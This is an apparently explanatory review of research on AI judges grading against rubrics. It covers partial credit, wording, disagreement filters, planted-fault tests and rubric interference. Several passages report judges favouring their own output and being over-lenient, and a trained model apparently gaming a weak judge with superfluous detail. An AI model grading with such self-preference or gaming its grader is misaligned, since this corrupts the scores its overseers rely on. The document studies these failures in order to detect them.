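If a report has 29 sound citations and one bad one, a rubric could let the judge answer "partially met". *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this option on a benchmark of 101 research questions with 2,593 expert-written criteria. Three judges (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and nine people graded the same 303 reports by three commercial research assistants. Macro F1 between judges and people was 0.53 to 0.57 with the verdicts "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", and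 rose to 0.72 to 0.76 when "partially satisfied" was merged into "not satisfied". Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

Some of that difference is arithmetic. Suppose a judge's verdicts have nothing to do with a person's, but the judge uses each verdict as often as the person does. F1 for each verdict then equals the share of cases that receive it. Those shares add up to 1, so macro F1 is 1/2 with two verdicts and 1/3 with three, however unbalanced they are. The averages of the nine judge-and-assistant combinations are 0.730 with two levels and 0.545 with three. As a share of what was possible beyond chance, that is:

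- two levels: (0.730 − 0.500) / 0.500 = 0.46
- three levels: (0.545 − 0.333) / 0.667 = 0.32

If the judges had kept 0.46 on three levels, macro F1 would have been 0.64. By this estimate, the extra class alone accounts for roughly half of the 0.185 fall (about 0.09). The rest is a real loss, caused by judges confusing "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied". Mistakes about what counts as fully satisfied lower both figures, because merging the other two verdicts leaves "satisfied" unchanged.

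The three research assistants ranked in the same order with and without partial credit, so this third level added little to this comparison. Google's assistant scored 67.7% with partial credit and 61.5% without it, OpenAI's scored 66.4% and 59.7%, and Perplexity's scored 56.6% and 48.7%.

The judges chose among three options and the researchers merged the answers into two levels afterwards, so the two-level figures do not show how well judges agree with people when they can only answer yes or no. A judge without a middle option might mark a half-met criterion as met when the staff would mark it unmet, so the criterion should state which answer such cases get. The foundation decides that one unsupported sentence is enough for "unmet". Under that rule, a report with one bad citation gets the same answer as a report with thirty, so staff who care about the difference should have the judge check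 each citation separately and let a program count the results.

### The range of the scale

Some qualities, such as clarity, are hard to reduce to a yes-or-no question. Li and colleagues had their students and models score the same 150 items on three scales. The intraclass correlation between the students' average scores and the models' was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale.

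This is weak support for always using 0 to 5. A range of 0 to 100 worked best for sentence similarity (0.928, against 0.905 for 0 to 5), and 0 to 10 worked best for open-ended chatbot answers (0.570 against 0.517). Each benchmark supplied only 25 items, and the differences between benchmarks were much larger than those between scales. Raters could also give fractions on every scale, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the experiment tested the numerical range and not the number of permitted scores. It therefore doesn't show whether a rubric should have, say, three levels or five.

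The study does show that evaluators should not change scales halfway through, because halving a score from a 0–10 scale does not reliably give the score the same evaluator would assign on a 0–5 scale. Li and colleagues converted each model's scores to a common range and compared them across the three scales. The correlation averaged 0.96 for moral choices but 0.74 for chatbot answers, where it was only 0.48 for the smallest model, Mistral-7B.

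### Worked examples

Short examples help a little. Sharma and colleagues compared criteria with and without a few examples in brackets, such as the name of a relevant study or policy. The examples raised macro F1 by 0.01 to 0.03 with two levels and by 0.03 to 0.04 with three.

Huynh and colleagues had judges score each essay quality in a separate request, then added background material and three sample essays, one good, one average and one poor. They found larger gains for one judge and none overall for the other. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose by between 0.01 and 0.11 on all 13 qualities across the three essay tasks, while Llama's rose on five and fell on seven. Neither judge changed much on instruction-following. Huynh and colleagues point out that the sample essays answered the same question as the essays being scored, whereas the instruction-following examples had different requirements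 from the ones the judge had to check. Anyone using an AI judge should therefore write examples for each criterion and test them on that judge.

*Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics* (2025) cites earlier work in which more detailed rubrics did not always improve automatic scoring, and in which removing some items that suited human markers even helped. When a language model expanded Sharma and colleagues' criteria with extra qualifiers and examples, macro F1 on two levels fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56, close to the 0.50 expected from unrelated verdicts. The human graders had used the original criteria, so part of the drop may have come from the judge correctly applying different requirements in the longer versions. Either way, the foundation would no longer be measuring what its staff had asked for.

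Evaluators can also let a model write the whole rubric. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) found that models write understandable criteria and that each model reliably applies the criteria it wrote. This tests whether a model is consistent with itself, so a person or another company's judge may still read the criteria differently.

### Wording and negation

Bagaria and colleagues studied whether the wording of a criterion affects the verdict. They trained a classifier to predict a judge's verdicts on HealthBench from the criteria alone, without the conversations or replies. Its balanced accuracy was 0.80 to 0.88. Criteria that the judge marked unmet were longer on average and contained "fail", "not" and "should" more often.

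This does not prove that the wording misled the judge, because some requirements are harder to meet than others, and even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criteria. Bagaria and colleagues therefore reversed the criteria for 1,000 conversations without changing the replies. The verdict changed as expected for only 16.8% of one model's replies and 32.2% of another's. In most of the other cases, the judge marked both the criterion and its reversal "unmet".

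A judge can sometimes be right to give the same verdict on a criterion and its reverse. A reply that mentions no dose meets neither "gives the correct dose" nor "gives an incorrect dose", so the test is fair only where the reversed criterion is an exact negation. The judge tested, Qwen2.5-7B, is also a small and old model. When the researchers kept the criterion but replaced a good reply with a bad one, the model's verdict changed in the right direction in only 37.7% of pairs. Much of the problem may therefore be poor judgment in general rather than sensitivity to wording.

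Newer models can still misread negated criteria. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a HealthBench criterion that a reply meets only if it does not seek more information from the user. Two judges graded a reply made up entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed the criterion, but then recorded it as met. GPT-6 Luna also recorded the criterion as met. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* avoids this problem by describing the error directly and giving it a negative weight. "Met" then means that the error is present, and the scoring formula subtracts the points.

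After all these changes, the foundation's criterion reads:

> Each cited source supports the sentence that cites it. Use only the source passages provided. The criterion is met if every passage supports the whole claim in its sentence. It is unmet if at least one passage contradicts the claim, supports only part of it or does not address it. Answer "cannot assess" if a passage is missing and none of the others makes the criterion unmet. For example, if a sentence reports a 12% fall in dropout across the district, the criterion is met if the passage reports the same fall across the district, and unmet if the passage reports it for only one of the district's four schools.

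### Dropping criteria on which judges split

Careful wording will not settle every criterion, and an evaluator with several judges can drop those on which they keep disagreeing. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, score each criterion by how often the judges are unanimous:

score = (1 + n_agree) / (2 + n_total)

Here n_total is the number of outputs graded on the criterion and n_agree is the number on which all judges gave the same verdict. The added 1 and 2 represent a neutral starting assumption, so a criterion with no data scores 0.5. The strictest version of the method keeps only criteria that score at least 0.80. If three judges are unanimous on nine of ten reports, the criterion scores 10/12, or 0.83, and the method keeps it, but if they are unanimous on only eight, it scores 0.75 and the method drops it. A criterion with perfect agreement on only two reports also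 scores 0.75 and is dropped, because two reports are too little evidence.

An earlier method kept a criterion only if the judges agreed on every output, which becomes unworkable as the number of outputs grows. If three judges each err independently 4.5% of the time, they will all agree on a given output about 87% of the time, on all of ten outputs about a quarter of the time, and on all 200 of the foundation's reports almost never.

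On JudgmentBench, a set of legal tasks with human labels, the filter raised kappa between the judges' majority vote and the human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. On two sets of financial criteria, kappa rose from 0.85 and 0.88 to 0.97, but a language model had supplied the reference labels there, so selecting for agreement among models was bound to raise kappa.

The filter removed more than half of each financial rubric, keeping 286 of 624 criteria in one set and 81 of 195 in the other. Chen, Sun and colleagues give no such count for JudgmentBench, so we don't know how many criteria were removed to raise kappa from 0.604 to 0.743. The increase does not mean that the judges got better at applying any criterion, because the second kappa covers only the criteria that were kept. If the hard criteria are also the important ones, the foundation will get more reliable scores on criteria that matter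 less to it.

Unanimity was also a poor predictor of which legal criteria the judges got right. The correlation between unanimity and how well the judges matched the human labels was only 0.127 on JudgmentBench, compared with 0.56 to 0.59 on the financial sets. On the legal criteria, 56–63% of the judges' verdicts were positive, compared with 47% of the human labels. A filter based on disagreement cannot detect leniency that all the judges share. If a third judge repeated the first two judges' mistake on the 40 reports that the specialist checked, the criterion about sources would still score 41/42, or 0.98.

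### Repairing criteria from judge disagreement

A criterion that judges disagree about can be rewritten and kept in the rubric. In an October 2026 experiment, Han and Kim tested whether disagreement among judges could guide the rewriting without any human labels. Their five judges were Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. They used three datasets that people had already graded: 400 news summaries from SummEval, 1,000 items from HealthBench and 360 chatbot replies from USR Topical-Chat.

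The procedure had four steps:

1. An editor model, Claude Opus 5.5, divided each quality in the rubric, such as coherence, into short clauses. HealthBench's 34 standard criteria stayed as they were, for a total of 75 clauses.
2. The judges applied every clause to about a fifth of the material and gave reasons. Han and Kim calculated how often each of the ten possible pairs of judges disagreed.
3. The editor rewrote the most contested clauses, up to five for each quality and never more than half of them. It saw the items that had split the judges and the judges' reasons, and it received clear examples to attach where the judges had been unanimous.
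4. The judges scored the remaining four-fifths of the material with the old and new rubrics.

Almost any edit that adds examples might raise agreement, so Han and Kim also created a control rubric. The same editor rewrote 23 clauses, as many as in the first edit, with the same instructions, but Han and Kim chose these clauses at random from those that the procedure had not selected. They fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests before the evaluation. The study also included three further versions of the rubric and took 129,770 requests in total.

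The table gives the differences with 95% intervals. It reports agreement between judges as Krippendorff's alpha, and agreement with people as Kendall's tau for SummEval, macro F1 for HealthBench and Spearman's correlation for USR.

| Dataset | Alpha, contested edits minus original | Alpha, contested edits minus random edits | Agreement with people, contested edits minus original |
|---|---|---|---|
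| SummEval | +0.069 (0.046 to 0.092) | +0.074 (0.047 to 0.097) | −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021) |
| HealthBench | −0.012 (−0.031 to 0.007) | +0.003 (−0.017 to 0.023) | −0.023 (−0.043 to −0.003) |
| USR | +0.027 (0.007 to 0.047) | +0.007 (−0.009 to 0.023) | +0.005 (−0.011 to 0.023) |

On SummEval, disagreement between judges did identify the clauses worth editing. Editing the contested clauses raised alpha from 0.577 to 0.646, while editing random clauses left it almost unchanged at 0.572. Presenting the rubric as a list of clauses, with no edits, lowered alpha slightly to 0.556, which is another reason not to expect much from splitting alone.

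However, the judges did not agree more with the experts. The interval for SummEval is compatible with a small loss or a gain of up to about 0.02, on a tau of 0.501. On all three datasets, the judges agreed with people slightly more after the random edits than after the contested ones, although none of those differences was statistically significant. The stronger judges also became less consistent with themselves on SummEval. Claude Opus 5.5 gave different scores in 11.3% of repeated comparisons after the edits, up from 8.6%.

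The other two datasets provide weaker evidence about the method. Only five of HealthBench's 34 criteria changed, which affected 15% of the items, and none of the five had suitable examples to attach. The apparent loss of 0.023 on HealthBench and the gain in alpha on USR were not significant after correction for multiple tests. The claim that consensus can rise without better agreement with people therefore depends on SummEval, where consensus clearly rose. Three of the five judges belong to the same model family as the editor, so the editor may have favored wording that those three read alike.

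The result makes sense given what the editor knew. If a clause has two readings, the judges' disagreement shows that both exist, but not which one the experts meant. For example, the foundation's judges might split over whether a source "supports" a sentence when it covers the same subject without confirming the claim. An editor could settle this by writing that covering the subject is enough. The judges would agree more, but the criterion would be useless to the staff. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find ambiguous clauses, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what the clauses mean.

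Researchers who classify interviews or news stories by hand have long worked this way and call it codebook refinement. Several people apply the draft categories independently, discuss the cases they disagree on, add their decisions to the codebook and try again on new material. The foundation can use disagreements between its judges to find the difficult cases, but someone who knows what the criterion is for should decide them. For example, if the judges split on 12 reports, a staff member grades them, gives a reason for each verdict and turns the reasons into a rule with one or two examples. *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics* automates part of this process by having a model revise the rubric after comparing its own scores with human ones, so the human scores guide how the rubric is interpreted.

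The staff should test the new wording on reports not used in the revision, because a rule written around 12 cases may fit only those 12. They should compare the judges with each other and with a specialist, and include some reports on which all the judges agreed, since the judges may share a misreading.

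## How judges depart from the rubric, and tests that show it

Judges can fail to apply even clear criteria. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on criteria they had first screened for ambiguity. They discarded any that depended on taste, combined several independent conditions or required information the judge would not have. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, contains 2,458 pairs of one output and one criterion, each with a human verdict. Of these, 1,615 concern research reports, averaging about 7,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and 843 concern the logs of coding agents, averaging about 49,000 tokens.

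### Scores against human labels

Two groups of people independently labelled every pair. They agreed on 90.4% of pairs (kappa 0.81), and Peng and colleagues rechecked the evidence to settle the rest. The table gives balanced accuracy for some of the judges, averaged over four categories of criteria.

| | Research reports | Coding logs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
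| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4 | 83.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6 | 61.7 |
| Average of the two human groups | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judge in each column comes close to the human average or slightly exceeds it, even though the comparison is biased in favour of the people. Peng and colleagues accepted a label wherever the two groups agreed, so a mistake that both groups made counts as correct, and a judge that gave the right verdict there would be marked wrong. Where the groups disagreed, exactly one of them was wrong, so the average measured human error rate is half the disagreement rate, or 4.8%, however many mistakes the groups shared.

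The people also had better instructions. They received training and nine decision rules, including one that an agent's plan to do something does not show that the agent did it. The judges received shorter prompts adapted from the benchmarks that supplied the material, so some of their errors may come from missing rules rather than poor reading.

Small differences between judges on the coding logs mean little, because only 145 of the 843 criteria were unmet. If unmet criteria are spread evenly, about 15 of the roughly 90 planning criteria are unmet, and one more mistake on those 15 lowers a judge's overall score by about 0.8 points. Differences between categories can be much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on planning but 72.1 on tool use, so a judge's score on the kind of criterion in an evaluator's own rubric is more useful to that evaluator than the overall score.

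### Accepting too little and demanding too much

Peng and colleagues compared the judges' explanations for their mistaken verdicts with the human reasons and found two main types of error. One is partial satisfaction, in which a judge marks a criterion as met when only some of the required evidence is present. For example, one criterion required a table row about a particular study to include the study's title, a statistical test and its findings on industry diversification. Qwen3.5-27B marked the criterion "met" because the row gave the market, the period and the main conclusion.

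In requirement expansion, a judge adds a requirement that is not in the rubric. One answer satisfied a criterion by describing a filter that detects matches with public code, but Claude Opus 4.7 marked the criterion "unmet" because the answer did not explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard.

A judge can also replace the criterion with a general idea of good behaviour. When a rubric required an agent to write to the user in Chinese, DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English. The foundation's judges similarly checked whether there was a citation rather than what the source said.

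Leniency can matter more when the judge's verdicts are used to train a model. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans and rewarded them for each criterion that a judge marked "met". They found that small models, which they could run themselves, were often too lenient as judges. Telling the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before grading made it stricter and brought its grades closer to those of Claude 4 Sonnet, a stronger judge. But after about 120 training steps, the smaller judge's scores kept rising while Claude's stopped improving on some guidelines. The later plans contained more superfluous detail, which Goel and colleagues suggest may have led the smaller judge to score them too highly.

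The same study built extra requirements into its grading. For each criterion, the judge also had to check seven general guidelines, such as cost efficiency and a well-justified rationale, and mark the criterion "unmet" if the plan violated any of them. Under this rule, Claude 4 Sonnet passed only 24.1% of the criteria for reference plans that another model had summarised from published papers. Human experts, who graded different plans, passed 73.8% of the criteria for the original model's plans and 79.8% for the trained model's.

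That gap does not prove that Claude was too strict. The reference plans often left out important details, and Goel and colleagues describe the experts as lenient because they passed criteria that a plan had addressed imperfectly. A panel of three leading models given the experts' instructions still had a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' consensus. Disagreement with people does not show which side departed from the rubric.

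Judges can also be too generous on graded scales by giving partial credit for weak evidence. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests which of two conflicting values an AI agent favours when it carries out a task. A judge reads the agent's log and scores the evidence for each value as 0 (none), 1 (partial) or 2 (clear). The judge might give a 1 to an agent that mentions a value but doesn't act on it. To discourage this, the instructions state that keywords alone are weak evidence and that actions and their results outweigh the agent's stated reasoning.

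On 100 logs, the judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with human psychologists' scores, and the judge and psychologists agreed in 92% of cases on which of the two values, if either, the agent favoured. Both figures could stay high even if the judge gave each value more credit than it deserved. The mean signed difference between their scores on individual criteria would be a better check for over-crediting.

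### Leniency toward a judge's own output

A judge may also be more lenient toward its own output than toward that of other models. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve models grade their own and each other's work on two benchmarks where a program determines the right verdict. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, which supplied 5,685 tests to use as criteria. They calculated a ratio for each judge:

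self-preference ratio = (share of its own failures that it passes) / (average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes)

On IFEval, the ratio was above 1 for eleven of the twelve judges but statistically significant for only two, at 1.08 and 1.30. The effects were larger on LiveCodeBench, where the ratio was about 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.0 for GPT-OSS-120B and 20.2 for GPT-5, although it was slightly below 1 for two judges. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge, with 97% of its verdicts correct. An accurate judge can have a high ratio if it rarely passes other models' failures. For example, a judge that passes 1% of their failures and 20% of its own has a ratio of 20.

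Strong models may simply make mistakes that are harder to spot. To test this, Pombal and colleagues grouped the programs by how accurately all twelve judges had graded them. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in the three harder groups. GPT-OSS-120B's fell to 1.1 in the hardest group, which was not statistically different from 1, so difficulty may explain much of its original result.

Even GPT-5's ratio could arise without the model recognising and favouring its own work. If it misunderstood a problem while writing a program, the same misunderstanding could make the program look correct during grading. But Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was related to a judge's ability to recognise its own output, which suggests that favouritism plays some part. Either way, an evaluator should avoid using a model as the only judge of its own output.

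A judge's bias toward its own replies can change a ranking. On HealthBench, GPT-5 scored its own replies about 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would predict, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own about 11 points higher. Llama 4 Maverick showed almost no such bias. Pombal and colleagues had no program to supply the right verdicts, so they used the majority vote of five judges as the reference. The figures therefore measure departures from the panel's verdicts rather than from verified answers. Llama 4 Maverick was on that panel, which may have made its own bias look smaller.

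### Stable verdicts with unstable reasons

A judge may give the same verdict every time but give different reasons for it. Shergadwala (2026), in *The Stability Trap*, tested this with two applications that write performance reviews and career statements for employees. Four models produced 320 texts from invented employee data, and each model judged every text 90 times. On average, repeated verdicts agreed more than 99% of the time. Shergadwala also grouped the judges' written reasons by similarity and measured what share fell into the largest group.

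| Criterion | Reasons in the largest group |
|---|---|
| The review has at most 200 words | 19% |
| The career vision is action-oriented | 35% |
| The headline is a punchy slogan | 83% |
| The review includes at least two project examples | 96% |
| The review uses a specified phrase about growth | 99% |

The judges gave different word counts from run to run when they checked the word limit, which shows that they were estimating. They also cited different words as evidence when they assessed whether the vision was action-oriented. They were much more consistent when they had to find a definite phrase or example.

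Unstable reasons do not always lead to wrong verdicts. If a review has 155 words, estimates of 150 and 160 both put it under the limit of 200, but Shergadwala's method treated even 155 and 156 as different reasons. Differences between estimates are a problem mainly when the length is close to the limit. The measured stability also depends on the number of runs, because the most common reason in five runs must account for at least 20% of them. For the word limit, the most common reason's share was 33% in groups of five runs and 19% across all 90.

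Shergadwala measured whether the judges' judgments were consistent, not whether they were correct. The judges were also old or small models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1. Newer models may count better, but an evaluator can avoid the problem by counting words with a program.

### Why the direction of error changes

Peng and colleagues describe GPT-5.4 as strict on coding logs, where it often treated optional conditions as requirements, but permissive on research reports, where it accepted partial reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 showed the opposite pattern, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was permissive on both.

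The proportion of met criteria may explain part of this. In RuVerBench, 698 of the 843 coding criteria are met, compared with 631 of the 1,615 research criteria. Suppose a judge is wrong about 10% of met criteria and 10% of unmet ones. On the coding logs, it would wrongly mark about 70 criteria "unmet" and 15 "met". On the research reports, it would wrongly mark about 63 "unmet" and 98 "met". Someone reading these mistakes might call the judge strict on one task and permissive on the other, though its error rates are identical. This could account for GPT-5.4's pattern, but not for Claude's. An evaluator should therefore compare the error rates on met and unmet criteria, not just count the errors in each direction.

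The form of the criterion also affects whether a judge that overlooks something will be too strict or too lenient. The judge will be too strict if it misses the example in a report that must contain at least one, and too lenient if it misses a bad source when every source must support its sentence. Gemini was too lenient on a criterion that required all the information in a report to fall between 2019 and 2023. It accepted the time frame that the report gave and missed older evidence further on.

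Conditional rules are also difficult to judge. Suppose a rubric requires an agent to notify the user if a test fails, but no test fails. The agent has neither followed nor broken the rule, but a judge using Peng and colleagues' coding prompt would have to answer "success" or "fail". Shergadwala left conditional instructions out of his study because, when an agent takes no action, a judge may be unable to determine whether it ignored the rule or had no reason to act. The rubric should specify which verdict to give when the condition isn't met.

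The same instruction can raise one judge's score and lower another's. Peng and colleagues added a request for explicit and complete evidence to the prompt and tested six judges on a fifth of the benchmark. On coding logs, it raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 8.5, but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. This is likely because a stricter prompt corrects a lenient judge but makes an already strict one reject too much. The sizes of these changes are uncertain because the sample probably contained only about 29 unmet coding criteria. One changed verdict in a small category could move the overall score by three or four points.

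### Paraphrases and formatting changes

An evaluator can find many of these problems before asking a specialist to grade anything. One simple test is to change something the rubric ignores. The foundation could turn the bulleted lists in 50 reports into prose, or have a model reword their paragraphs, while keeping every fact and citation the same. The judge should return the same verdicts on both versions.

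Some verdicts will change by chance, so the foundation also has to grade the original reports twice. Suppose 15 of the 500 verdicts change when the judge grades the same reports again, and 45 change when it grades the reformatted ones. The extra 30 changes are probably due to formatting. If most of them go from "met" to "unmet" when the bullets are removed, the judge has been giving credit for layout.

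Formatting affected judges in Dev and colleagues' tests, but staff should read some of the changed verdicts before treating them as errors, because a reworded sentence may have lost a detail that the criterion requires. The foundation can test the rubric the same way, by rewording a criterion without changing its meaning.

This test cannot detect a mistake that the judge makes on both versions. For example, a judge that accepts any citation as support will do so whether the answer is a bulleted list or prose.

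### Deliberately broken answers

The foundation can test whether a judge notices failures by adding faults to reports that clearly meet a criterion, one fault per report. Staff might delete the sentence that states which years of literature the report covers, or replace a source passage with one on the same subject that does not support the claim. They then know that the right verdict is "unmet" without asking a specialist to grade the whole report.

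Deleting the years from the report should change only one of the ten verdicts, the one on the affected criterion. If the verdicts on clarity and sourcing also fall, the judge is showing a halo effect. Real differences in quality cannot explain those lower verdicts, because the rest of the report is identical.

Even a crude version of this test can reveal a weak judge, as when Bagaria and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B bad medical replies in place of good ones.

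Planted faults reveal leniency, but not whether a judge adds requirements. To test for that, staff can take a report that fails a criterion and add exactly what the criterion requires. If the report doesn't state which years it covers, they could add "This review covers studies published from 2015 to 2025." A judge that still answers "unmet" has either missed the sentence or applied an extra requirement, such as a reason for choosing those years. Its explanation may help staff tell which happened.

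The test covers only the faults that someone thinks to plant, and planted faults are often more obvious than real ones. A judge may catch a source about the wrong country but miss one that supports only half of a sentence. Staff should therefore include partial failures, such as a source that reports a fall in dropout at one school, cited for a sentence that claims a fall across the whole district.

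### Required quotations of evidence

The foundation can also ask the judge to quote the supporting passage before giving each verdict. A program then flags any quotation that does not appear in the report or its sources. Staff can compare the remaining quotations with the criteria, which is much faster than reading every report in full. For agent logs, Dong and colleagues have the judge list the numbered steps that support each score.

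Repeating this request shows where the judge's evidence changes between runs. In Shergadwala's study, the judge's reasons were very stable for criteria that required exact phrases, but not for one that required an "action-oriented" vision. If the foundation's judge quotes a different passage on each run, the criterion may need a clearer definition.

Asking a judge for evidence can also change its verdicts. In early experiments, Goel and colleagues got better-grounded scores when they asked a judge to identify violations than when they asked directly for a yes-or-no verdict or a number. The foundation should therefore test the judge with the same prompt it will use in practice, including any request for quotations.

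Even a real quotation may not justify the verdict. Gemini could have accurately quoted the time frame of 2019 to 2023 and still missed the older evidence. When a criterion applies to every citation, the judge should return one passage per citation, so that a program can check whether the judge skipped any. A quotation also doesn't prove how the judge reached its verdict, because a model can settle on an answer and then find text to support it.

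### Code checks for countable criteria

A program can check some criteria, such as a word limit, a required heading or a minimum number of sources. The foundation can run the program and the judge on the same reports and count how often the judge wrongly marks a criterion "met" or "unmet". Including reports written by several models, among them the judge model, also tests whether the judge favors its own output.

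Pombal and colleagues tested twelve judges on tasks where they could obtain right answers without human labels. The judges' accuracy ranged from 81% to 91% on IFEval and from 46% to 97% on LiveCodeBench. Even the best judges were wrong on about one in eleven IFEval instructions, all of which code could check.

Once the foundation has written a program to check a criterion, it should normally use the program's result rather than an AI judge's. Shergadwala recommends this and would reserve AI judges for questions of meaning. The criterion still needs a precise definition, because two programs can give different lengths for the same report if only one counts the headings and reference list.

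A judge's accuracy on countable criteria is a poor predictor of its accuracy on other criteria. A judge may be bad at counting words but good at deciding whether a source supports a claim, or the reverse.

### Item response models

An item response model, a method from educational testing, looks for unusual patterns in the full table of verdicts. A simple version for several judges is:

log-odds of "met" = quality of the report − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the judge

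Log-odds are another way to express probability. A value of 0 means a 50% chance of "met", 1 means 73% and −1 means 27%. Suppose a report has a quality of 2 and a criterion has a difficulty of 1. A judge with a severity of 0 has a 73% chance of marking it "met", while a judge with a severity of 1 has a 50% chance.

The foundation would fit the model to all the verdicts from its three judges and look for where the model's predictions fail. Suppose the model predicts that judge A will mark 130 of the 200 reports "met" on the criterion about sources, but judge A marks 180. General leniency cannot explain the difference, because the model already accounts for it. Judge A probably reads this criterion differently from the others, and staff should look at the reports where the judges disagree on it.

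A more detailed model also estimates discrimination, which is how closely the verdicts on a criterion follow the overall quality of the reports. Low discrimination may mean that the judge is guessing, or that the criterion measures something unrelated to the rest of the rubric, such as length. Staff should therefore read some cases before removing the criterion.

Pombal and colleagues used a related statistical model on HealthBench to find when judges were most likely to over-credit their own replies. The model included a separate baseline for each judge and each conversation to account for the judge's general leniency and the conversation's difficulty. Self-preference was stronger on criteria that describe an error, where a verdict of "met" deducts points, and on topics such as communication and emergency referrals. It was relatively weak on criteria about following instructions.

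An item response model takes its baseline from the judges' own verdicts, so it cannot detect a mistake that they all make. If all three judges accept any citation as support, the model will estimate that the criterion about sources is easy to meet.

### The RAND harness and screening without labels

Evaluators can run some of these tests with RAND's open-source Judge Reliability Harness, which generates altered versions of their own items and checks how the judge responds. Some alterations change only the wording, length or formatting, so the verdict should stay the same, while others change the answer so that the verdict should be reversed. Dev and colleagues used this software to show that no judge they tested was reliable on all their benchmarks.

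The software uses a language model to write the altered items, and that model can make mistakes. A paraphrase may omit a required fact, or an answer meant to fail may still meet the criterion. A person should check a sample, especially of the items the judge appears to get wrong. Good results apply only to the kinds of change the software makes, and real reports may fail in subtler ways.

The foundation can use these tests to narrow its choice of judge before paying for expert grading. Suppose it starts with five candidates. Two change many verdicts when the formatting changes, and another misses most of the planted faults. The foundation drops those three and compares the other two on ordinary reports, much as DeShong and colleagues compared judges without expert labels.

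Disagreement between the remaining judges can show which criteria need attention. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found less self-preference after removing criteria on which judges often disagreed. Agreement is harder to interpret because judges may share a mistake, as the foundation's first two judges did about citations. Staff could have found that mistake without a specialist by planting a citation to a source that was on the right subject but did not support the claim, but only if they had thought to test for it.

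## Grading many criteria, steps and items in one call or in several

The foundation needs 2,000 verdicts, but it can choose how many requests, or calls, to send to the judge. It can send one criterion and one report at a time (2,000 calls), the whole rubric with each report (200 calls), or the whole rubric with ten reports at once (20 calls). Larger calls are cheaper because the judge reads each report or each criterion fewer times. But the other criteria and reports in a call may affect a verdict, so two equally good reports may get different verdicts on the same criterion.

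Rao and Callison-Burch's Autorubric grades each criterion in a separate call by default, so three judges grading a report on ten criteria make 30 calls. The separate calls are meant to keep judges from confusing criteria and to reduce halo. Sunkavalli found that separate calls roughly halved halo in essay scoring.

### Rubric interference

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the name "rubric interference" to changes in a verdict that depend on which other criteria are in the same call. The study describes four tests for it, all of which keep the reply and the criterion fixed:

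- **Adding criteria:** the judge grades a criterion alone and then together with the rest of the rubric.
- **Removing criteria:** the judge grades a criterion in a large set and in a smaller set taken from it.
- **Reordering criteria:** the judge grades the same set in five random orders.
- **Injecting criteria:** the judge grades the set again after the researchers add criteria from unrelated conversations, which it should ignore.

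The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B and three sizes of Qwen3 as judges on HealthBench, with at most ten criteria per conversation. The table compares each judge's verdicts when it graded the criteria separately with its verdicts when it graded the whole set together.

| Judge | Verdicts unchanged | Conversations with every verdict unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 34% |
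| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 22% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 8% |

The figures in the last column are imprecise because the researchers kept only 50 of their 500 HealthBench conversations for testing. The 36% is therefore about 18 conversations, with a 95% interval from roughly 24% to 50%.

Random variation does not explain the changes, because repeated calls to the same model with the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time for every model. But that figure may overstate how firm the verdicts were. The study's evaluations used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most likely next token. If the repeats did too, a judge that was almost evenly split between "met" and "unmet" would have given the same answer every time, and a small change to the prompt could have reversed it.

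Reordering alone had nearly as large an effect as adding the rest of the rubric. Qwen3-32B gave the same HealthBench verdict 90.0% of the time when the order changed and 89.2% of the time when the researchers added unrelated criteria. Always using the same order hides this variation, but the verdicts still depend on the order chosen.

Graded scores changed more often. Qwen3-32B gave the same score in separate and joint calls on 72.0% of criteria in ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions scored from 0 to 4. Its scores matched on 70.1% of criteria in FLASK, a set of general instructions, even though each reply had only three criteria. In one FLASK example, a reply filled in a blank about business ethics without citing a source. Qwen3-14B scored it 3 for comprehension, 3 for factuality and 4 for readability in separate calls, but 4, 2 and 4 in a joint call. The total was 10 both times, so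 comparing only the totals would have missed both changes.

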